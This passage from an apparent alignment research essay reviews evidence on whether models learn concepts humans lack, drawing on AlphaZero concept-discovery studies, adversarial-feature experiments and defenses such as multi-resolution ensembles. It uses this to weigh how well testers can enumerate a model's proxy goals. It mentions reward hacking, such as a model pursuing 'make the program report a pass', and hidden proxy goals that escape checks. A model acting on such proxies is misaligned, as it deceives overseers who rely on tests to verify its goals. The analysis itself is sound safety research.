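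Brain scores have the same limitation. The formula needs only the parts of a representation that help predict brain activity, and it can give the rest a weight of zero. A model with every feature the brain uses and a million more could therefore get an excellent score. When a brain score stays level as a model grows, the model may have stopped learning, or it may be learning things that the recordings do not capture.

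The results are therefore weak evidence on whether capable models acquire features outside human concepts. If larger models had lost everyday concepts, these tests should have shown a steep decline, but they mostly show a modest rise or a plateau. This counts against the idea that models replace human concepts with foreign ones as they grow. The results don't settle whether models keep the human concepts and add others, which is the possibility that matters most for enumeration.

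Hong and colleagues come closest to testing for additions. They checked whether a model's ratings explained any of the listeners' brain activity that the human ratings did not. GPT-3.5's ratings did so on nine dimensions, GPT-4o's on five, and GPT-4.1's on two (emotion and causality). Each addition was still a different way of applying a dimension that people had defined, and it counted only if it helped predict human brain activity.

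A more direct test would reverse the prediction. Researchers could try to predict each of a model's features from human ratings or brain activity and then examine the features they could not predict. Some would be noise, and others would be familiar concepts that the ratings omitted. To find out whether any were foreign to human concepts, the researchers would have to show people examples of each feature and see whether they could learn to recognise it.

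## What systems stronger than people show in chess and mathematics

A program that plays a game better than any person is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. Chess is especially convenient because players have written down what they know about it for centuries, and one rating scale measures the skill of both people and machines. Researchers can examine a chess program's internals, pick out what seems new, and try to teach it to the world's best players.

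The best-known sign that a machine can have concepts people lack comes from go. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its 37th move surprised Lee and the commentators and proved exceptionally strong. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) cites "move 37" as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. But AlphaGo may have found the move by searching further ahead with familiar ideas, so one brilliant move is little evidence of a new concept. Better evidence would be a pattern inside the program that recurs in many positions and leads to similar plans.

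### Human concepts in a self-taught player

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network by training probes to predict them from the activity in each layer. The concepts included whether a player still has both bishops and how safe the king is. Some came from the formulas in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the team programmed 116 others. They repeated the test on versions of the network saved over a million training steps, to compare weaker versions with stronger ones.

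Many of the concepts became much easier to read from the network after about 32,000 training steps. AlphaZero also came to value the pieces much as people do. In a model that predicted the network's evaluations from the number of pieces on each side, the weights for knights, bishops, rooks and queens settled close to the conventional values after about 128,000 steps. AlphaZero had no human data, so shared training data can't explain this agreement. The agreement is some of the best evidence that the structure of a task can lead very different learners to the same concepts, although the task here was a game that people invented.

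For a few concepts, the agreement later weakened. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, then harder again. Its measure of material, the total value of the pieces, became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. Olah predicted this rise and fall. However, the probes tested for Stockfish's formulas, and a stronger player may use a better definition of a threat. The probes could also detect only what a weighted sum of the network's activity can express.

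One apparent difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish was easy to describe. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was least accurate. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. They suggest that AlphaZero's network already takes such captures into account, while Stockfish leaves them to its search. Without examining the positions, someone might have mistaken the mismatch for a concept foreign to people.

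Most of the human concepts became easier to read over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers, then levelled off or declined. The later layers may be selecting a move or computing features that were not on the team's list. When the team used an automatic method to split the network's activity into recurring parts, most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He could describe the improvements in ordinary chess terms, first as a better grasp of material, then as a better sense of king safety and of which attacks would succeed. But the latest version he judged was only 128,000 steps into training, so his descriptions don't cover anything AlphaZero learned after that.

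Separate training runs also differed in the moves they favored. In one well-known opening, two of four runs strongly favored one reply and the other two strongly favored another. Many experts consider the replies equally good, so the runs could differ in this way without having different concepts.

### Searching for concepts without a list

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero without starting from human ones. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activity, called a *concept vector*. They wanted concepts that lead to plans, so they studied sequences of moves instead of single positions.

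The search began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Choosing well in these positions probably depends on something the program learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it prefers and other lines that it considered and rejected. The network represents the position after each move as a list of numbers. Call this list z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for a rejected one. The team looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

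v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where v · z means multiplying the matching entries of v and z and adding the results.

Suppose the network used only three numbers. After the first move, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and the rejected line gives (1, 3, 3). After the second, they give (4, 2, 6) and (3, 4, 2). Only the first number is higher in the preferred line both times, so v = (1, 0, 0) separates the two lines. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and many vectors could separate a single pair of lines by chance. The team therefore compared the preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that a plan is meant to keep low, such as the loss of a piece.

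Once they had a vector, they could search for other positions in which it separated the preferred line from a rejected one, and use those positions as examples of the concept. They could do this without naming the concept or knowing what it was.

### What AlphaZero's games add

Schut and colleagues compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games to decide which layers to search. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and calculated the *rank* of its representations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the rank was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. The input boards had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human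 games, so the input does not explain the difference.

The team takes the higher rank as evidence that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts missing from human games. This evidence is indirect because AlphaZero's network produced both sets of representations and nobody measured the grandmasters' own concepts. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but have strong opponents who rarely allow it. The network had also learned from games like AlphaZero's, so it may represent positions from those games in finer detail than positions from human games. Rank is also a count of directions rather than concepts, and a direction along which the representations hardly vary counts as much as one that matters in every game.

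### Two filters

The search produced many vectors that stood for familiar concepts or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first filtered them by *teachability*, meaning whether another network could learn the concept from examples. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play but had not yet learned the concept. They took the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's examples.

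This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. That figure does not measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts a person could learn, because the requirement tests what the student already knows before any teaching. If earlier versions of AlphaZero already chose the same moves in most of the examples, the candidate was unsuitable because there was little left to teach.

The team then trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more on this test than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more when tested on random positions, so the examples may have improved their chess in general as well as teaching them the particular concept.

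The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each concept vector from a limited number of directions, taken either from human games or from AlphaZero's, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a better reconstruction at every number tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. Like the rank comparison, this filter measures novelty against recorded games, not against what grandmasters know.

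### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, who all held or had held world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

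| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16. The journal version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15 (47%), but its stated gain matches the 44% in Schut and colleagues' preprint. In total, the players solved 13 puzzles before studying and 24 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

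Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven.

The study also had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the players learned the particular concepts or just learned to look for the kind of odd move that AlphaZero plays. The team acknowledges the second possibility but argues that world-class players already look for unusual ideas routinely. The puzzles in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, although the team assigned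 them at random.

A player's answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a player who found a different move of equal strength would get no credit. Because AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, agreement with it is a sensible but imperfect guide to the quality of their answers.

Even with these weaknesses, the results are evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. They can't establish what share of its concepts people could learn, because the team searched only for concepts that a sparse vector can represent and selected those that another network had learned from examples. The five concepts on which the players failed to improve may still be learnable, since each player had only four examples to study and limited time.

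The students were some of the best chess players alive, and each puzzle took them considerable time. If only people at the very top of a field can learn concepts from stronger systems, most fields will have few possible students. Olah expected teaching such concepts to take more and more effort.

### A queen sacrifice

One of the puzzles shows what the players were trying to learn. In a position from early in a game, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has made one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is on h6.

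A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White gets no immediate attack in return and continues to bring out pieces, but the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better with that pawn and would be losing without it.

The same concept vector produced a second puzzle, in which AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation it later offers a pawn on b4, close to its own king, where people usually avoid opening the board. The grandmaster missed the idea in both puzzles but called the queen move "useful" and the b4 advance "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

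Each of these plans can be explained in familiar chess terms, as forcing a weakness, giving up material or improving the position of the pieces. The grandmaster was surprised to see these ideas used in these positions. It is much harder to describe what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term or preventive aims, but they admit that the exact connection isn't clear. They also found statistical links between the vector and the known chess concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces.

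This may be a concept that people can be taught but can't yet describe, or the vector may group positions that have little in common. Two correct answers out of four don't show which explanation is right.

The team defines superhuman knowledge to include both new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge and knowledge that people don't have at all. Most of what they describe seems to be the first kind. They report that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against human principles, and that it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board than people do. A list of familiar concepts might include every idea in such a combination but omit the combination itself.

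### Do later layers become alien?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the case for foreign concepts more directly. It studied a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, and tested whether probes could detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and *knight outposts*, where pawns protect a knight deep in enemy territory. In the early layers, the best probes reached accuracies of up to about 85%. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is guessing.

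Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model thinks less like a human as it becomes more capable, and that its later layers "think like aliens". But they studied only one model, and its layers are successive steps in a single calculation, so layer 15 is not a stronger player than layer 2. Researchers would need to compare models of different strengths, as McGrath and colleagues did with versions of AlphaZero, to find out whether stronger models' concepts are less like human ones.

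The fall in accuracy doesn't show that non-human concepts replaced the human ones. The model may use a human concept in its early layers to judge a move, then pass only the judgement to later layers. The study did not look for non-human concepts in those later layers, so it can't show that there were any.

Two of the three methods also read only the part of the representation that belongs to the proposed move, so they could miss information about the rest of the board that is stored elsewhere. The third method read the whole representation and found a similar decline, but it was much less accurate overall. On ordinary chess positions, its accuracy never exceeded 67% for any concept in the main results, compared with about 86% for the best method. Because it was bad at detecting concepts that another method detected easily, the decline it found is poor evidence that the concepts had disappeared.

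The results for AlphaZero, by comparison, are mixed. Many of the human concepts that McGrath and colleagues tested levelled off in later layers but did not disappear, and a probe for whether one side could checkmate on the next move became more accurate all the way through the network. Schut and colleagues' preprint also reports that an earlier form of the sparse-vector method still found human concepts at layer 19. That test measured success differently, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly, but evidently not every strong chess program loses human concepts in its late layers.

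Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. The probes, which had been trained on ordinary chess, did worse, and the team took this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but the drops in their results range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, and most are below 10. Part of the drop could also come from the probes, which had learned to recognise each concept only in ordinary positions.

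### Proofs written by an AI system

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, written largely by an unnamed and unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. One paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who responded: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal."

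Other mathematicians were less impressed. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up a favourite problem and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it at once. OpenAI has already corrected or withdrawn several papers. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers found nonsensical explanations and some results that others had already proved. About 300 of the results are in a form that a computer can check.

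Mathematicians have not yet settled whether the proofs use familiar ideas or new ones. Most of the early debate has been about whether the results are correct and readable, and how the release will affect the profession. Tom's Hardware reports the complaint that the results have not opened new fields of mathematical understanding. This is at most weak evidence that the ideas were mostly familiar, because the complaint came within weeks of the release. Researchers expect to need years to check the work, and a new idea could easily take longer than that to grow into a field.

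In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same problem, alleged that the company had used their ideas, and OpenAI denied it. If Buckmaster and Alpöge are right, at least some of the important ideas behind the proof came from people.

An unreadable proof may be wrong or just badly written, so it is not necessarily evidence of foreign concepts. If a computer has checked the proof, each step follows from explicit rules, and every new term is ultimately defined in terms people already use. Any concept that appears in the finished proof can therefore be described, although the description may be too long to be useful.

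A readable proof doesn't reveal which concepts the model used to find it. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying, but the answer doesn't show how the program found the factors. It might have tried one prime after another, or it might have used the fact that 8,051 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). In a longer proof, the model might likewise find the main step with a feature that people lack, then justify it entirely in familiar terms.

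OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning but not the prompts, according to International Business Times. Written reasoning may reveal more than a finished proof, but the model could use features that never appear in the text.

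## Whether a feature without a name would become a goal

A model could represent thousands of features that people cannot describe and still acquire a proxy goal as simple as "move right". Anyone trying to enumerate the proxy goals a model might acquire needs to know how likely training is to produce each one, and the number of candidates is weak evidence of that.

### Counting candidates and weighing them

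In an invented example, a small model has 20 candidate proxies that each fit its training as well as the intended goal does, and people have names for 16 of them. A larger model has 200 such candidates, and people have names for 40. Suppose each model acquires one of its candidates as a goal, and testers check for every candidate that has a name.

If all candidates are equally likely, the testers miss the small model's proxy 20% of the time (4 of 20 candidates) and the larger model's 80% of the time (160 of 200). But if there is a 95% chance that the larger model's proxy is one of its 40 named candidates, the testers miss it only 5% of the time. They would then miss the larger model's proxy less often than the small model's, even though the larger model has 40 times as many unnamed candidates.

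The 95% figure requires a strong preference for named features. Each named candidate would have an average probability of about 2.4% (0.95/40) and each unnamed one about 0.03% (0.05/160), so a named candidate would have to be 76 times as likely as an unnamed one. Keeping the larger model's miss rate at 20% would still require a ratio of 16. People who trust lists of named proxies are therefore assuming that this preference exists and that it grows stronger as the number of unnamed candidates increases.

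There is some reason to expect training to favor features that people have words for. Training tends to find features that are easy to learn and useful in many situations, and people tend to coin words for things that many of them have found useful in many situations. But an ordinary training score is no higher because a feature has a name.

### Dogs labelled as frogs

The best evidence that models learn features people cannot perceive comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked why a change too small for people to notice can make a classifier misidentify a picture. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning its sign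 tends to match the label. It is *robust* if it stays useful after an opponent has made the worst permitted small change to every picture.

A cat's ears are a robust feature, because slightly changing the shade of each pixel cannot remove them. A *non-robust* feature can also help to classify ordinary pictures, but a tiny change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training uses both kinds because both improve accuracy.

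The team then tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including dogs, frogs and ships.
2. For each training photograph they picked a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "always the next class on the list".
3. They altered the pixels very slightly so that the classifier assigned the photograph to the new class.
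4. They changed the label to match. To a person, the result was an ordinary photograph of a dog with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new classifier on nothing but these photographs.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The new classifiers had the following accuracies:

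| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is lower, but it is stronger evidence. Every dog in that training set is labeled "frog", so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would label every real dog a frog. The new classifier got 43.7% of the ordinary photographs right. It must have learned something from the alterations that people do not see and that also occurs in real photographs of frogs.

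### How often training chose the hidden pattern

The fixed-rule experiment comes close to directly testing which proxy a model learns in training. A rule based on the visible object and a rule based on the hidden pattern fit the altered photographs equally well, but people could name only the first.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the experiment and measured how often the new classifier followed each rule on ordinary photographs. Which rule it followed more often depended on how the alterations were limited. When the change to any one pixel was capped, 23.7% of the classifier's answers matched the hidden pattern and 40.4% matched the visible object. When the total change to the picture was capped, 33.2% matched the hidden pattern and 27.3% matched the visible object. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) report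 that the classifiers in the original experiment also followed the hidden pattern more often than the visible object.

These results fall far short of a preference of 76 to 1 for features that people can see. But each percentage pools many features, so it doesn't give the odds for a single pair of candidates. The third step of the experiment also gave the hidden patterns an advantage. The team altered each photograph until the first classifier strongly favoured the new class, which may have made the patterns more pronounced than they are in nature.

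Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment should also work in reverse, because the names of the classes are arbitrary. If somebody added the hidden frog pattern to every photograph of a dog and left the label as "dog", a classifier trained on those pictures would tend to call real frogs dogs. Based on the original paper's figures, it would give the shifted answer 43.7% of the time. A person checking the training set would find every picture correctly labelled.

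### Real patterns or quirks of one classifier

Critics doubted that the new classifiers had learned anything hidden. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of visible features, and trained a simple classifier on the altered photographs using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% with the random labels, so visible traces explain part of that result. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so the traces may explain a larger share than the comparison suggests. With the fixed-rule labels, the simple classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the objection does not account for the fixed-rule result, which is the stronger evidence of the two.

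Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new classifier was merely copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot be copying the old one's internal numbers. It may well be copying the old one's features, which is what they had claimed. The copy would work on real photographs only if those features did.

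Nakkiran showed that some adversarial images contain nothing to learn. Nakkiran looked for alterations that fool one classifier while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still favour the true class. When the change to each pixel was capped, these alterations fooled a freshly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard ones. A new classifier trained on relabelled pictures of this kind got just 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. A classifier can therefore be easy to fool because of a flaw in that particular network, which Nakkiran calls a bug, so being easy to fool is not enough to show that it uses hidden features.

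Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, successfully repeated the relabelling experiment and developed a way to tell the two cases apart. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different starting points and checked whether an altered picture also changed the copies' answers. Very small alterations were often bugs, while most larger ones used features that the copies shared. They also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures. Pictures altered in the standard way kept their false label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of those designed to fool a single network went back to their true class. A pattern that survives cropping and rotation and works on several networks is probably a real regularity in the photographs.

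The most serious challenge is about how widely such patterns are useful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made one set of pictures containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set, both with labels in the ordinary way and by several methods without labels, such as restoring pictures after adding noise to them. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify objects from each network's representations, as a share of what the same training method achieved with natural pictures.

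On Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of photographs, the robust features kept 88% of that accuracy when the network learned from labels and 86% when it learned to remove noise. The non-robust features kept 65% with labels but only 14% with noise removal. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method and are not truly useful.

This fits the argument that a model with more tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its input, and it suggests that broad training should make such features less prominent. It is less reassuring about goals, because a proxy goal has to fit only the score that developers use, and a shortcut that suits that score alone could still become the goal. Li and colleagues also found that the label-free methods did not produce robust networks, and that adversarial images made for one method rarely worked on another, so each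 method apparently had its own weaknesses.

Some researchers attribute adversarial images to interference between features, which overlap when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this interference may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. They found that changing the amount of overlap in small networks changed how easy they were to fool. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that overlap alone can make networks vulnerable in artificial settings, and that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps.

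If overlap is the main cause, some alterations may work by disrupting a network's detection of ordinary features, and there would be less reason to think the network has a foreign concept of a frog. It is not clear that overlap could explain the fixed-rule result, in which classifiers learned to recognise real frogs from pictures of other things. The 2025 paper presents overlap as an addition to explanations based on the data, so both may be partly right.

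### Invisible is not the same as indescribable

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans, but their experiments mainly show that the features are hard to see. People can sometimes describe features they cannot see. For example, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed in a comment on the paper that a model can classify pictures from their high-frequency part alone, meaning the finest changes from one pixel to the next. "The finest detail in the picture" is a short, accurate description of where that model's information comes from, though it doesn't explain what distinguishes a frog from a dog.

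These experiments did not try to teach people to recognise the hidden patterns, perhaps with software that exaggerates them, so some patterns may be teachable. The results show that ordinary training can produce models that rely on features no inspector would think to list, which supports part of the fourth premise in the argument for undescribable proxies. However, the experiments used fairly small image classifiers and did not measure whether more capable models rely on such features more or less.

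### Showing a classifier several resolutions at once

If training could be made to favour visible features, the odds in the invented example would shift towards named proxies. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to do this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* by imitating human sight. As the eyes move, a person sees an object in many slightly different views, some sharp and some blurred, whereas a classifier usually gets one sharp, still picture. They made copies of each picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarged them to the same size, and added noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. The classifier had to identify the object from the whole stack at once. The blurred copies lose faint patterns in individual pixels but keep large shapes.

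When an alteration to an image makes a network classify a dog as a car, the network's earlier layers often still give "dog". Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore also combined predictions from many layers, using a method that prevents one badly mistaken layer from deciding the result.

The alterations that fooled this classifier often made sense to people. According to the essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the change from "cloud" to "mountain" added a dark outline and turned the white of the cloud into snow, and the change from "elephant" to "dinosaur" made the animal green and gave it spikes. The essay takes this as a sign that human-like visual concepts depend partly on how developers set up the learner.

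Fort and Lakshminarayanan also claimed that their classifier was hard to fool. They reported that it still identified about 72% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and about 48% of those in the harder CIFAR-100, when a standard set of attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They had not trained it on adversarial images, which is the usual way to make a classifier robust.

### The robustness claim under stronger attacks

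The claim has not held up well, although the first attempt to refute it was wrong. In late 2024 a group that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to zero. Fort found an error in their program and documented it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The program applied the limit of 8 steps separately to each of up to 20 rounds, so the total could reach 160 steps, a change anyone could see.

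The group acknowledged the mistake and joined forces with other researchers. In the corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), they kept to the limit and still fooled the classifier most of the time. They worked with classifiers trained from the public code, and tested 100 pictures from each collection:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
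|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Strongest attacks by Zhang and colleagues | 10.9% | 13.6% |

An attack program normally finds a harmful alteration by following the slope of the classifier's error uphill. The random noise and the unusual way of combining layers made that slope so jagged that the standard attacks could not find harmful alterations, even though they still existed. Zhang and colleagues found them by averaging over the noise and by designing their alterations on a simpler version of the classifier before applying them to the real one.

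In the earlier note about the programming error, Fort had tested a stronger version of the classifier, which used all 54 available layers, against attacks that stayed within the limit. Its preliminary accuracy on CIFAR-100 was more than 20%, which is better than 13.6% but less than half of the original 48%.

The same note argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the classifier did. The result is intriguing but comes from two selected pictures and a restricted choice of answers. Zhang and colleagues looked at their own altered pictures and found that only some of the changes made sense to people.

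Multi-resolution training seems to give visible features more weight, since many of the alterations resemble the new class. But the classifier still has other weaknesses that people would not recognise, and a determined search finds them. Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that a classifier can respond to changes in a humanlike way and still be easy to fool. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* mentions only the original result, so its claim that the new concepts align "dramatically better" with human ones needs qualification.

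### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

An image classifier has no goal in any ordinary sense. Whether a system that learns hidden features will also pursue them depends on how its reward works, and the case that it will rests more on argument than on measurement.

Human labels do not guarantee that a model learns human concepts, even though people label what they perceive. In the relabelling experiments, people had labelled the original photographs, but ordinary training on them still produced classifiers that relied on patterns nobody could see. Those classifiers learned from a fixed collection, in which a real frog and the hidden frog pattern always occur together. An agent that learns by trial and error, however, produces its own results, and a human rater can judge each one. If the agent produces the hidden pattern without a frog, the rater sees no frog and gives no reward.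 A hidden proxy can survive this only if the agent never separates the pattern from the frog during training.

Human rating also encourages another kind of proxy, such as "whatever the rater will take for a frog". Anyone can describe that proxy, and it should be among the first that testers check for.

A program that scores answers automatically does not favour features that people can perceive. If it checks whether code passes a set of tests, it rewards familiar methods and methods no programmer would recognise equally. The scoring rule can still be described, because somebody wrote it down, and "make the program report a pass" is an obvious proxy to list.

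Proxies without names could instead come from the steps on the way to the reward. AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, but to win, AlphaZero has to judge which positions are promising. Some of the features it uses to judge them were missing from human games. If training gave a system like this a lasting preference for positions with such a feature, whether or not they led to a win, its proxy goal would have no name. The CoinRun critic's preference for positions near the end wall was similar but easy to describe, because the game contained little else.

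The two kinds of reward often mix. Collecting a human judgement on every attempt is expensive, so developers commonly train a *reward model*, a network that predicts what raters would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. The raters' concepts then affect the system only through another trained network, which may have hidden features of its own. Unlike the raters, the reward model might keep rewarding the hidden pattern when the frog is missing. Human feedback can therefore lose much of its advantage over an automatic score.

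These considerations suggest that unnamed proxies would most likely come from training on automatic scores or on reward models that nobody rechecks, but they don't show how likely such proxies are.

### Near-copies of human concepts

A proxy that is missing from a list may be almost the same as the intended goal. For example, a language model's "sentiment" may agree with human sentiment on nearly every ordinary text, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but still differ from it on some texts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan distinguish agreement in most cases, which ordinary tests measure, from agreement in all cases, which testers can examine only by searching for exceptions.

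The exceptions matter more when a system pursues the concept hard. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a classifier's concept of an apple matches the human one on natural pictures, but a picture adjusted to be as apple-like as possible for the classifier stops looking like an apple to people. Trying to get the highest possible score is enough to cause this, even without an opponent. Fort and Lakshminarayanan connect the problem with *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

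Suppose a system rates pictures for how apple-like they are. Its ratings run from 0 to 10 and agree with people's, except that one in every 10,000 pictures contains no apple but gets a rating of 100. A tester who examines 1,000 random pictures has only about a 10% chance of seeing one of these exceptions. A system that searches 100,000 pictures for the highest rating has a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one, and it will then choose an exception because all the other pictures are rated 10 at most.

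A weak system might pursue a near-copy of a human concept harmlessly for years, while a stronger system with the same near-copy would soon find the cases where it differs from the human concept, because it searches more. But a more capable system may also have a more accurate copy, as Olah's theory of increasingly crisp concepts predicts. The outcome depends on whether accuracy or search improves faster. If the exceptions became 100 times rarer but the system searched 100 times as many pictures, it would be just as likely to find one.

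The exceptions also have to be rated higher than the other pictures. If the odd pictures had ratings between 0 and 10 like the rest, the system would not favor them, and a small error in the concept would usually cause only a small error in the result. Adversarial images suggest that highly rated exceptions are common for image classifiers, because a program can usually find a picture that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

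Near-copies also undermine any count of candidate proxies. Nakkiran observes that under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, every robust feature has a non-robust partner that agrees with it on all the data. Goh suggested building such a partner by adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, visible one. On ordinary pictures the mixture works like the visible feature, but a tiny change to the fragile part can overturn its result. The number of such mixtures is unlimited, so the count depends on where one stops counting.

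Mixtures of this kind cannot explain the relabelling results. If the features had been mixtures, the alterations would have changed only the useless part, and the new classifier would have connected the visible part with the wrong label and failed on ordinary photographs. But mixtures are a serious problem for enumeration. The list would contain the visible feature but not the same feature with an invisible flaw. Testers who found that the system responded to the visible feature as expected might conclude that it had the intended goal. To catch the flaw, they would have to search for inputs on which the system and people disagree.

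### The proxies that researchers have documented

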